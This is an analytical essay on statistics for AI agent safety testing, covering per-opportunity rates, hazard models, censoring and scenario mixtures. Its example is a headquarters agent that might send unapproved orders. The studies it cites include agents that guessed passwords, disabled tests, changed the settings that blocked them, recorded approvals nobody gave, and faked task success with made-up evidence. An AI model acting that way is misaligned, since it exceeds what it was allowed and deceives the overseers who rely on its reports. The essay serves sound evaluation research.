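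An agent may also stop because it can't do the work. When no rule forbade the action, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, took it in only 63.9% of runs. When the rule was in a document, and without persistence, the model used none of the work tools in 19.1% of runs. Its violation rate there was 59.8%, lower than the 64.9% for the larger gpt-oss-120b. If all the violations happened in runs that used a work tool, excluding the other runs raises the rates to about 74% for gpt-oss-20b and 69% for gpt-oss-120b.

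In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that they could not finish without outside help, for example because the source folder was read-only. A rule written beforehand determined the step at which an agent had seen enough to know that it was stuck, which was on average step 7.5 of a possible 80. Agents then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used up the whole budget. Every unsafe request, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, came after that point.

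The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. Runs that exhausted the budget fell to 6.7%, and runs with an unsafe request after the agent got stuck fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents also made fewer calls once stuck, 17.5 on average, but that explains only part of the drop, because runs with an unsafe request also fell from about 1.0 to 0.4 per 1,000 of those calls. A small drawback was that ten runs gave up on temporary faults that would have cleared.

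Several recent tests have a separate category for runs that stop short. *LEASH* (2026), a paper on robot safety, sorts runs into harm, safe success, and safe but incomplete. *BARC-Bench* (2026) separates safe completion from "deferral", in which the agent stops and asks the user. For the headquarters, it would also help to separate runs that reached an opportunity to misbehave from those that didn't, and to mark runs cut off by the step limit, because the agent might have failed later (statisticians call this censoring).

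### What to do with runs that contain no action

Testers who record stops must also decide whether to count them in the denominator. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models in economic roles such as setting wages and managing a portfolio. They classified each decision as a compliant action, a violation or no action, and divided the number of violations by the total of violations and compliant actions. They reported the share of decisions with no action separately, so that an agent gets no credit for doing nothing.

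Their sensitivity analysis covers GLM-5, an open Chinese model, in the groups of cases where it often took no action. In one group, where the user asked for a wage below the legal minimum, GLM-5 took no action in 71% of cases. Its violation rate is 17% if no action counts as compliance, 57% if those cases are excluded, and 88% if no action counts as a violation. Ling and colleagues say that their qualitative conclusions hold under all three methods. That is plausible for their broad finding that no model was reliably safe, but the method clearly matters for anyone who wants to know how GLM-5 responds to this request. Since the analysis covers only one model, it also can't show whether the choice of method would change the ranking of models.

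Leaving out these cases is harder to justify than leaving out the unread runs in Lia and Dipta's study. An agent that never read Michael's email had no opportunity to obey it. GLM-5 did receive the request for an illegal wage, and its doing nothing may have been a refusal, which is the desired behavior. A better rule is to drop runs in which the agent never had an opportunity to misbehave and keep those in which it had one and declined. When the agent had the opportunity but just made mistakes, as AutoGLM often did, neither category fits, and testers should report those runs separately.

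### Objections to counting opportunities

The definition of an opportunity can bias the rate. A judge who looks for opportunities after reading how the episodes ended will easily find the ones that led to failures and overlook many in which the agent behaved well. If the judge finds only the failures, the rate is 100%. Testers can prevent this by writing the definition before the runs, as Chen and colleagues did, or by planting the cues themselves. Lia and Dipta also checked in advance that the agent could find each cue, that it had some reason to act on it, that doing so would be a real violation and that it knew enough to decline. Records of real use contain no planted cues, so the definition will be rougher.

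A more serious difficulty is that a model can create its own opportunities to misbehave. In Lee and colleagues' runs, some agents changed the setting that blocked them or recorded an approval that nobody had given. If the testers counted only the opportunities they had planted, these failures would have no denominator, or would inflate the rate for some unrelated opportunity. It seems best to count them per episode and report that rate next to the rate per opportunity.

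The reach rate can also reflect the model's judgement. A careful agent might avoid opening a file it doesn't need, and would deserve some credit for avoiding that opportunity to fail. But in Lia and Dipta's data, the agents that missed cues were mostly the weak ones. Across models, the rate of reading the authority message had a correlation of 0.97 with the rate of passing the same tasks without hazards. Upgrading to a more capable model could therefore raise the episode rate even if the new model were no more inclined to fail at any given opportunity.

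Predicting failures in deployment from a rate per opportunity also requires knowing how often opportunities arise there. The 46% rate for the authority hazard would mean 4.6 failures per 100 tasks if agents read such a message in one task in ten, but fewer than 1 in 2,000 if they did so in one task in a thousand. The test can't measure this frequency, because in 195 of their 206 scenarios Lia and Dipta added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages, which directed it to the cues.

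Suppose the headquarters runs 300 test episodes without a failure, and in 60 of them an unapproved order was ready to send, once in each. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1% per episode but 4.9% per opportunity. If every real episode includes one such opportunity, the testers can rule out only rates above 4.9% per episode. If one in 50 does, the bound is about 0.1% per episode, provided that real opportunities are no more tempting than those in the test. The testers can estimate how often opportunities arise much more easily than they can estimate the failure rate, because they can count opportunities in records of past missions without waiting for a failure.

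## Converting between units when the failure rate is constant

The headquarters sets its limit per mission, but most of its testers' evidence is per step or per episode. To convert between these units, the testers have to make an assumption about how the risk of failure changes during a run, and the simplest is that it stays constant.

### The hazard

The *hazard* at a given step is the chance that an episode fails there, given that it has not failed before. Suppose that, out of 1,000 episodes, 100 first fail at step 1 and 90 first fail at step 2. Those 90 are 9% of all episodes, but the hazard at step 2 is 10%, the same as at step 1, because only 900 episodes had not yet failed.

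*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents in episodes of up to 20 steps. The event is a "claim", an action that ends the agent's run. The hazard at each step is the chance of a claim among agents that have not yet made one.

To complete L steps without a failure, an agent must avoid a first failure at each step in turn. With h1, h2 and so on as the hazards,

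P(no failure in L steps) = (1 − h1) × (1 − h2) × … × (1 − hL)

If the hazard is the same number p at every step, whatever happened earlier, the product becomes (1 − p)^L, and

P(at least one failure in L steps) = 1 − (1 − p)^L ≈ 1 − exp(−pL)

Like the rule of three, the approximation holds when p is small. If pL is also small, the result is close to pL, so testers can multiply p by L. When pL is larger, multiplying overstates the risk. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of making at least one error passes 50% at 69 steps, whereas multiplying gives 69%.

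Suppose that the headquarters agent has a constant hazard of 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 steps. Then

- per 40-step episode: 1 − 0.99995^40 ≈ 0.20%
- per 200-step mission: 1 − 0.99995^200 ≈ 0.995%

This agent just meets the requirement of fewer than 1 failing mission in 100. Converting from episodes to missions gives the same rate, 1 − (1 − 0.001998)^5 = 0.995%. Conversely, a limit of P per mission corresponds to a limit of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/L) per step, so a 1% limit per mission allows a hazard of about 1 in 19,900 per step.

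The p in these formulas is the rate of first failures. Using the earlier log's 0.53% of failing turns as p would predict failures in 41% of 100-turn episodes, about twice the true share, because that figure includes repeat failures. The rate of first failures, 2 in 1,900, predicts about one failing episode among the ten long ones and about one among the 90 short ones.

Both failures in the log occurred in long episodes, but this is only weak evidence that long episodes are riskier per turn. Long episodes contain 1,000 of the 1,900 turns, so if the failure rate per turn were constant, both failures would fall in long episodes about 28% of the time.

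### How much clean testing each unit requires

The testers can now ask how long a clean record they need in each unit. As before, they want an agent at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure.

| Unit | Rate to rule out | Clean units needed | Steps they contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.005% | 59,914 | 59,914 |
| Episode | 0.1998% | 1,498 | 59,920 |
| Mission | 1% | 299 | 59,800 |

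The requirement is about 59,900 steps in every row. The rows differ slightly because of rounding up to whole units and because a rate of 0.005% per step is 0.995% per mission, not exactly 1%.

The agreement holds for any mission length. N clean missions of L steps give an upper bound on the per-step hazard of 1 − 0.05^(1/NL). When the testers convert this bound to missions, L cancels and they get 1 − 0.05^(1/N), the bound they would have calculated from the missions directly. Counting steps therefore does not make complete missions more informative.

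Assuming a constant hazard lets testers use runs that don't add up to complete missions. Suppose they have 500 clean episodes, or 20,000 steps, but only 15 of those episodes make up complete missions, three in all. Three clean missions give an upper bound of 63% on the probability of failure per mission. If the hazard is constant, the 20,000 clean steps are equivalent to 100 clean missions, and the bound falls to 3.0%.

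The right bound depends on how the hazard changes over a mission. Suppose an agent never fails in the first 160 steps, then has a hazard of 0.00025 per step in the last 40 because of what it has accumulated along the way. It also fails in 0.995% of missions. But if each test episode starts afresh and lasts 40 steps, the agent never reaches the dangerous part, so even a million clean steps would give no information about how often its missions fail. A dispute over whether to count steps or missions is therefore a dispute about whether the hazard is constant. If it is, only total exposure matters, and one episode of 59,914 steps would be as informative as 1,498 episodes of 40 steps.

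Testers can sometimes choose a unit in which a constant failure rate is more plausible. If an order becomes ready for signature only at step 35 of each 40-step episode, the hazard is zero at almost every step. Running twice as many episodes and stopping each at step 20 would keep the number of steps the same but remove every opportunity to send an unapproved order. The chance of failure per complete episode may still be constant, in which case converting from episodes to missions is safe. If opportunities instead arise at random throughout an episode, the hazard per step is the chance that one arises times the chance that the agent fails at it, and counting steps works well.

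### The howitzer and its mean time between failures

Military testers have long made the same conversion for equipment, with hours in place of steps. In continuous time, a constant hazard means that the time to failure follows the exponential distribution. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the handbook of the US standards agency, notes that no other distribution has a constant failure rate. If θ is the mean time between failures and t is the length of the mission, then

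P(no failure during the mission) = exp(−t/θ)

DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, applies this to a howitzer. A mean of 62.5 hours between failures and an 18-hour mission give exp(−18/62.5), or 75%. So "a mean of 62.5 hours" and "a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission" are the same requirement, as long as it is reasonable to assume an exponential distribution. (A 2024 manual, DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies*, has since replaced the guidebook series that included this guidance, but the arithmetic is standard.)

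DOT&E advises testers to use the duration-based version where it makes sense, "to maximize information". In a pass/fail record, a howitzer breakdown in hour 2 counts the same as one in hour 17. Suppose 3 of 10 missions fail and each stops at its first failure. The pass/fail estimate of mission success is 70% regardless of timing. If the breakdowns came at hours 2, 3 and 4, the howitzers ran for 135 hours in total, so the estimated mean time to failure is 45 hours and the estimated chance of completing a mission is 67%. If they came at hours 15, 16 and 17, the total is 174 hours, the mean is 58 hours and the chance is 73%.

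Lillard (2013) measures the gain in a different setting in *Censored Data Analysis*, a set of slides from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Aircraft searched for a target ten times and found it seven times within about six hours. Counting successes gave 82% confidence that the true chance of detection was above one half. Using the detection times, and treating the three misses as searches that might have succeeded later, gave 93% confidence from the same ten searches. This required assuming that detection times follow a log-normal distribution.

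For rare dispositional failures, using failure times gains little or nothing. When no run contains a failure, there are no failure times to use, and each complete mission only adds its full length to the total. Duration-based counting then helps only by giving credit for partial missions, and that credit depends on a constant hazard.

DOT&E's other example is less convincing. A bomb that must survive a 2-hour flight with 99% probability needs a mean of 199 hours between failures. The guidance calls such a requirement unreasonable because no bomb will fly for more than 50 hours. But the 199 hours is the 99% requirement in another unit, and with that mean about 22% of bombs would fail within 50 hours of flying. In the same way, the headquarters agent can need a mean of 20,000 steps between failures although no mission lasts more than 200.

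### What has to be true for total exposure to be enough

According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), the usual Pentagon reliability calculation assumes that a repaired system is as good as new, that every system tested has the same distribution of failure times, and that this distribution is exponential. For an agent, these assumptions would mean that nothing carries over from earlier runs, that every scenario has the same risk of failure, and that the failure rate stays constant during a run. The Council accepts that the standard measures will often be appropriate, but sees no scientific basis for ruling out other distributions. It adds that only the exponential distribution gives exactly one mission reliability for each mean time between failures.

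Samaniego and Chong (1999) explain in *On the Performance of Weibull Life Tests* that, if the assumptions hold, the "total time on test" contains all the information in the data about the failure rate. Testing more systems at once then only makes the test finish sooner. They warn that this practice can yield "highly misleading results" when the exponential model is wrong.

Total operating hours can be misleading when the failure rate is not constant, as an example from Zelen and Dannemiller (1961) shows. The test runs 28 systems, stops at the 14th failure and is designed to distinguish a mean life of 1,000 hours from one of 500. If the failure rate is constant, the test wrongly accepts systems with a 500-hour mean life 10% of the time. If the rate rises moderately with age, the error rate is 46%, and if it rises steeply, 98.5%, because many of the hours in the total come from systems that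 are still young and rarely fail. A tester who replaces long missions with many short episodes takes the same risk.

Software can have this problem even though it does not wear out. Roltsch (2025), in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, describes a Patriot missile battery's failure to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in February 1991. A programming error made the battery's tracking calculation less accurate the longer the system ran, and it had been running for over 100 hours. A hundred one-hour test runs would have added up to about the same exposure but probably missed the fault.

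### Ord's half-life for AI agents

The best-known claim that AI agents have a constant hazard comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). Ord used data from METR, an organisation that measures what agents can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The tasks take people from a second to many hours, and agents succeed less often on the longer ones. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the human working time at which its fitted success rate is one half.

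Kwa and colleagues fitted a two-parameter curve to each agent's results. Ord replaced it with a one-parameter exponential curve and judged that it fitted about as well overall. On this model, an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The chance of completing one 60-minute task is the same as the chance of completing six 10-minute tasks in a row.

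The constant-hazard model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons are generally 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard implies a factor of about 3, so the agents were less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts. In 2026, Ord abandoned the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, based on a new analysis of METR's data.

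Small errors in the shape of the curve matter most at high reliability. Ord's model puts the 99% horizon at about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, or less than a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Any requirement like the headquarters' 1% depends on that end of the curve, and Kwa and colleagues say their data are too limited to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

Ord's hypothesis is about skill, not disposition. Human working time is a poor measure of exposure to temptation, since an eight-hour programming task may give an agent no chance to exceed its authority, while a two-minute payment may give it one at almost every step. Recovery also affects the two kinds of failure differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that an agent can make an error, correct it and still complete its task, so multiplying step reliabilities can understate task success. But if a requirement counts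 any mission in which the agent sent an unapproved order, correcting the order later doesn't undo the failure.

### How measured runs depart from simple compounding

A set of success rates can follow the constant-hazard formula even when the hazard is not constant. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, mostly small or older ones, on artificial tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the formula (1 − p)^L fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. But the exceptions were large. On a task of following a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 steps. With 16 steps, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.87², or 76%, but the measured rate was 13%.

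Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and describes this as a rising hazard. The fall does not establish a rising hazard, because the averages include steps taken after a first error, and Mittal finds that agents rarely recovered from one. Accuracy per step would therefore fall during a run even if the chance of a first error never changed.

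Averaging before converting can mislead, as another of Mittal's figures shows. Mittal projects a 42% success rate on 8-step tasks from a mean reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is only 2%. The 42% could be right if Mittal converted each combination of model and task separately and then averaged, because combinations with near-perfect steps still succeed on most 8-step tasks. Testers whose scenarios vary widely in difficulty should also convert each scenario's rate before averaging.

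*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding of errors is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Some of the coding agents it discusses show measurable warning signs before they fail, so the chance of failure at a step depends on what has already happened. In Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that collapse into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers. A single failure rate per step would not describe either kind of run. The meltdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context window was.

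Most of this evidence concerns competence, but *The Horizon Gap* also describes how the hazard of a forbidden act could change abruptly. Long-running agents often compress their earlier history to save space, and this can omit a safety rule given at the start. If the headquarters agent lost the rule about officers' approval this way at step 120, its hazard could jump at that step, and 40-step test episodes would end too early to show it.

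## Estimating how the failure rate changes along an episode

Short tests can miss a hazard that appears late in an episode, just as they can miss one that appears late in a mission. Suppose the headquarters agent never fails in the first 20 steps of an episode and has a hazard of 0.0001 at each of the next 20. Its average hazard is 0.00005 per step, and it fails in 0.20% of complete episodes. Both figures match those of the constant-hazard agent that just met the headquarters' requirement, but the two agents can produce very different test results. Each test in the table uses 60,000 steps.

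| Test | Chance of seeing a failure if the hazard is constant | Chance of seeing a failure if the hazard is all in steps 21 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 single-turn prompts | 95% | 0% |
| 3,000 episodes stopped at step 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 1,500 complete episodes | 95% | 95% |

The first two tests would also miss an agent that has a 1% hazard at each of steps 21 to 40 and would fail in 63% of its missions.

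Testers rarely know in advance where in an episode failures are most likely. To find out, they have to run episodes to their full length and record the step of each first failure.

### Episodes that end before a failure

An episode that finishes at step 15 without a failure shows that the agent got through 15 steps, but not what it would have done at step 16. Such an episode is censored, like a run cut off by the step limit, and testers have to decide how to count it.

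Take 20 test episodes of a much less reliable agent, with a limit of 40 steps. The agent fails in five episodes, completes its task early in 13 and reaches step 40 without a failure in two. A method that Kaplan and Meier published in 1958 uses each episode for as long as it lasted. At every step where a failure occurs, the testers divide the number of failures, d, by the number of episodes, n, that reached that step without failing. The share of episodes that would still be clean is then

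(1 − d1/n1) × (1 − d2/n2) × …

with one factor for each step that had a failure.

| Step | Episodes that reached it without failing | First failures | Share that got past it | Estimated share still clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 19/20 | 95.0% |
| 12 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 88.7% |
| 25 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 66.5% |
| 33 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 44.3% |

Only 15 of the 20 episodes reached step 12 because one had failed and four had finished their tasks. An estimated 56% of episodes would contain a failure if all of them ran for 40 steps. The simple count is 5 in 20, or 25%. That figure is correct for a user whose episodes end early as often as these did, but it understates the risk of a 40-step episode because most of the clean episodes ended before the later steps. Dropping the 13 episodes that finished early gives 5 in 7, or 71%, which is too high because all 13 were clean.

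The end of the curve is the least certain part. The fall from 66.5% to 44.3% comes from one failure among three episodes.

The method also assumes that episodes that ended early would have gone on to fail as often as those that continued. A fixed step limit satisfies this assumption because it cuts off episodes regardless of how careful the agent is. The assumption may not hold if the agent itself decides when to stop. If it tends to stop when it notices that a rule blocks its task, the episodes that continue will mostly be ones in which it did not notice, and the curve will overstate the risk for the episodes that stopped.

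### Regression on the hazard

A survival curve describes one group of episodes. To learn whether a condition, such as a deadline in the instructions, changes the risk, testers can fit a regression to the hazard. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses the standard form:

log[h / (1 − h)] = α(t) + β × x

h is the hazard at step t, and h / (1 − h) is the odds of a first failure at that step. α(t) is a separate baseline for each step, x is 1 if the condition applies and 0 if it does not, and β is the effect of the condition. The data have one row for each step that an episode reached without failing earlier. An episode that first fails at step 12 has eleven rows marked 0 and one marked 1. A clean 40-step episode has 40 rows marked 0, and a censored episode has rows only until it ends.

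The baselines show how the hazard changes along the episode, but estimating them requires observed failures. If the headquarters ran 1,500 complete episodes with an agent whose failure rate was at the limit, it would expect three failures, far too few to estimate 40 baselines. The testers could instead divide the episode into two or four blocks and estimate one hazard for each. Even with no failures, they could bound the hazard in each block. The second half of 1,500 clean episodes contains 30,000 steps, which gives an upper bound of 0.01% per step. Running 3,000 episodes only to step 20 would give a tighter bound for the first half but no bound for the second.

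The experiment behind the formula was modelled on the marshmallow test, in which a child may eat one sweet now or wait and get two. Each run had up to 20 steps and ended early if the agent made a "claim", meaning it announced that it was eating the marshmallow. The researchers ran eight models a total of 84,540 times, varying whether an agent saw what its peers were doing, whether it had to question itself before acting, and whether its instructions gave it an age or a craving for the sweet. They report that 17.6% of runs ended early, but their count of 14,025 such runs is 16.6% of the total.

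About 6.2% of runs ended at the first step. The published survival rates imply an average hazard of only about 0.7% at each of the other 19 steps, so the first step was about nine times as risky as a later one. The models differed, and the researchers sorted them into three shapes:

- GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly flat hazard.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a spike at the start.
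- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a late one.

The researchers classified only 15 failures from GPT-4o-mini in roughly 10,000 runs, so "flat" means little more than "low" for that model. In the regression, telling an agent that it was a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of eating at any step by 8.65, which would raise a hazard of 1% to 8%. Seeing the other agents' choices had no measurable effect.

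The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about misconduct. Eating the marshmallow breaks no rule, the agent has only two possible actions, and nothing it does at one step changes the situation at the next.

### When conversations and sales talks go wrong

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied something closer to a dispositional failure. They asked nine models academic questions and then challenged the answers with up to eight follow-ups, such as an appeal to experts or an impolite challenge. The event was the first turn at which a model gave up its correct answer. They kept only conversations that began with a correct answer (36,951 turns), so a failure usually means that the model gave in, not that it didn't know the answer. This selection also means that the data can't be used to estimate the failure rate on the opening turn.

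The researchers concluded that the risk changes over the eight turns and describe it as accelerating. They compared several kinds of survival model, including the popular Cox model, which assumes that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn, much as the single β does in the regression above. That assumption failed for abrupt changes of wording between one user message and the next, which sharply raised the risk. On conversations held back for testing, models without the assumption had about half the prediction error, 0.18 against 0.34 on the study's scale. Testers who use a single β should therefore check whether the effect differs between early and late steps.

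Estimates of a changing hazard can also be used to warn of failures. Li and colleagues turned one of their models into a monitor that estimates the risk of failure over the next two turns. It raised an alert before the first failure in 76% of the 88 test conversations that failed, and raised a false alert in 19% of the 52 that did not.

They also report that a large total change of wording over a conversation protects the model, and suggest that models adapt. This is harder to accept, because a longer conversation has more time to accumulate change, so surviving may cause the large total rather than result from it. They also report that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change had a median survival of only 4.2 turns, which does not fit with protection. Because the follow-ups used eight different tactics, some of the change in risk between turns may come from the change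 of tactic.

*R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) reports failures that a single-turn test would miss. Qin and Zhao tested eight models as sales agents, one of them with four additional sets of instructions, against simulated customers. Each run had at most six agent turns. The eight models applied a rule correctly 89.9% to 99.1% of the time when asked about it in a single question. In conversation, 8,815 of 10,944 runs ended in an unsafe failure, for example because the agent kept selling after the customer declined. Of the failed runs, 5.34% first failed in turn 1 and 72.9% in turn 3 or 4.

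These percentages are shares of the failures, not hazards. Calculating a hazard also requires the number of clean runs that reached each turn. Qin and Zhao report that 560 clean runs used all six turns, but they don't report when the other 1,569 runs without an unsafe failure ended. The table gives the hazard under the two extreme assumptions about when those runs ended.

| Turn | Runs that first failed | Hazard if the 1,569 runs lasted six turns | Hazard if they ended after turn 1 |
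|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 471 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 962 | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 3,757 | 39.5% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 2,669 | 46.4% | 63.8% |
| 5 | 838 | 27.2% | 55.3% |
| 6 | 118 | 5.3% | 17.4% |

On either assumption, the hazard rises about tenfold or more between turn 1 and turn 4 and is much lower by turn 6. We can't tell whether it drops steeply or only slightly at turn 5 without the missing information, which would have fit in one more column.

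The failure rate probably rises more because agents gain opportunities to fail than because the conversation gets longer. In 7,698 of the 9,632 runs that did not end safely, the failure was continuing to sell after a refusal, which an agent cannot do until the customer has refused. The simulated customer followed a script that raised the pressure on a schedule, so a different script would probably move the peak. The runs are also variations on only 19 distinct situations, and software labelled the failures without a published check against human judgement.

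### When coding agents go wrong

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, from seven models in three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each run and settled the final labels. The labels included the "decisive error", the mistake that in hindsight determined the failure. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. Half of the runs were beyond recovery by about step 12, but outward signs of trouble typically appeared only around step 16.

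Most of these errors are failures of skill, but the study also found a dispositional failure that followed from them. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent faked success, for instance by making up evidence that the task was complete. In 84% of those cases, the faking began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover. The hazard of this kind of deception therefore depends on what has already gone wrong. A test that used easy tasks or stopped after a handful of steps would produce few runs that can't recover, and so few chances to see an agent lie about one.

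*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) locates the turning point differently, by restarting agents from successive points along 60 recorded coding runs and measuring how often the new continuations succeeded. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in that success rate. It came at a median of 27% of the way through the run, close to the 26% that step 7 of 27 represents. But the spread was wide, with nine runs going wrong in the first five steps and nine only at the last step.

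The two methods differ more on how long a run can still recover. The annotators found a median of one step between the decisive error and the point of no return, while the restarts gave a median of 19. The agents and tasks were different, but the method probably explains part of the gap, because a transcript can show only that an agent did not recover, whereas restarting the run many times can show that it could have.

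Neither median proves that the hazard falls during a run. First failures come early even when the hazard is constant, because an agent can first fail at step 30 only if it has survived the 29 steps before. With a constant hazard of 5% per step and episodes of 40 steps, half of the failing episodes have failed by step 12, 30% of the way through. The same caution applies to Mittal's runs on artificial tasks, where first errors were concentrated near the start. To detect a falling hazard, testers have to compare the failures at each step with the number of runs that reached it.

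### How a mixture of scenarios imitates a falling hazard

Even the correct calculation can mislead when scenarios differ in risk. Suppose that 10% of the headquarters' test scenarios are dangerous and carry a hazard of 5% at every step, while the agent never fails in the other 90%. The testers do not know which scenarios are dangerous, so they pool all the episodes.

| Steps completed without a failure | Dangerous scenarios as a share of those left | Pooled hazard at the next step |
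|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 0.31% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 0.19% |
| 40 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The pooled hazard falls to a seventh of its starting value, although the hazard in each scenario never changes, because episodes from dangerous scenarios fail and drop out of the count, leaving a growing share from safe scenarios. In a dangerous scenario, the hazard at step 41 is still 5%, so the last column doesn't show that the agent settles down after a risky start or that long episodes are fairly safe once they are under way.

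The mistake also affects conversions between units. In this example, 4.0% of episodes fail within ten steps. Compounding that rate over four blocks of ten steps gives a 15% failure rate for a 40-step episode, but the true rate is 8.7%. The 15% estimate is too high as an average across users and too low for a user whose work resembles the dangerous scenarios, who would face an 87% risk.

Mixing episodes with different constant hazards can make the pooled hazard fall but never rise, because the riskiest episodes tend to drop out first. A rising pooled hazard is therefore good evidence that risk grows within at least some episodes, and Qin and Zhao's sales conversations show such a rise. The later fall in their data is not good evidence that risk declines within episodes, since the runs that reached turn 6 may have come from easier situations or more careful models. Similarly, the marshmallow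 experiment pooled 64 sets of conditions for each model, so some of the drop after the first step may come from agents in the most tempting conditions leaving early.

Differences between runs can also make errors appear to cause one another. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that, in software tasks, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Earlier errors probably do cause part of this gap, since an agent that has edited the wrong file will tend to keep working on it. But a gap would also appear if some runs were difficult throughout and others easy throughout.

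*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) offers some evidence that runs differ from the outset. It tracked how closely agents followed the standard sequence of tool calls for a task. The gap between successful and failed runs widened steadily from the first tenth of the run to the end, which looks like gradual drift. But runs that left the sequence early had already been following it less closely before that point than runs that left it late. Comparing the two groups would therefore mix the effect of a deviation with whatever made the runs different beforehand.

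Repeated runs of the same scenario can reveal a mixture of dangerous and safer scenarios. In the headquarters example, two runs of a randomly chosen scenario would both fail 7.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% if every scenario carried the same 8.7% risk. Once the testers know which scenarios are dangerous, they can draw a separate survival curve for each and see that its hazard is flat. But when failures are very rare, they may see at most one failure per scenario, too few to draw a curve.

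### Ord's revision and Zhao's reply

The same problem is at the centre of a dispute over whether AI agents become more reliable as a task goes on. The analysis that led Ord to give up the constant hazard in February 2026 was another researcher's, and it used a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution, which has the form

P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where t is the time that a person would need, s sets the scale, and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's original half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Every model had an estimated k below 1, with values clustering around 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37. Newer models had lower hazards throughout, but k had hardly changed over the years.

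With k at 0.6, an agent does better on very long tasks than Ord predicted and worse on short ones. On a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, it would succeed 35% of the time instead of 25%. Its 99% horizon would be about 1/1,160 of its 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is one hour, the 99% horizon is about three seconds, compared with about 50 seconds under the constant-hazard model.

Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR's log-logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, but Ord leaned towards the Weibull as more plausible in advance.

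In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that such a curve cannot show whether the hazard rises or falls during a task, however well it fits. Each task in METR's data has one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks, not the early part of a task with its later part. If tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for agents, the mixture can bend the curve exactly as a falling hazard would. Zhao proves that, if difficulty multiplies the hazard and has the same spread at every length, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any true k of 0.6 or more, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Ord acknowledged in a footnote to the 2025 paper that averaging tasks with different constant rates would make the overall hazard seem to fall.

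Zhao addresses this by looking at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If the hazard is constant, doing a one-hour task twice is just as risky as doing an equally difficult two-hour task once. If the hazard falls with time, the two one-hour runs are riskier, because the agent goes through the dangerous beginning twice. If it rises, they are safer, because neither reaches the more dangerous second hour.

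Let Z be the difficulty of a particular task, so that the chance of success is exp(−Z × (t/s)^k). Two independent runs of that task both succeed with probability exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task of length 2^(1/k) × t. Averaged over tasks, the chance of two successes at length t therefore equals the chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t. Testers can plot both curves from repeated runs and measure the ratio between the lengths at which they reach the same height. A ratio of two means the hazard is constant, a larger ratio means it falls and a smaller one means it rises.

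Zhao illustrates this with three agents that have identical success curves but different hazards. On tasks at the 50% horizon, each agent succeeds half of the time. Zhao's formula gives these chances that two runs of the same task both succeed:

| Hazard within each task | k | Chance that both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 43% |

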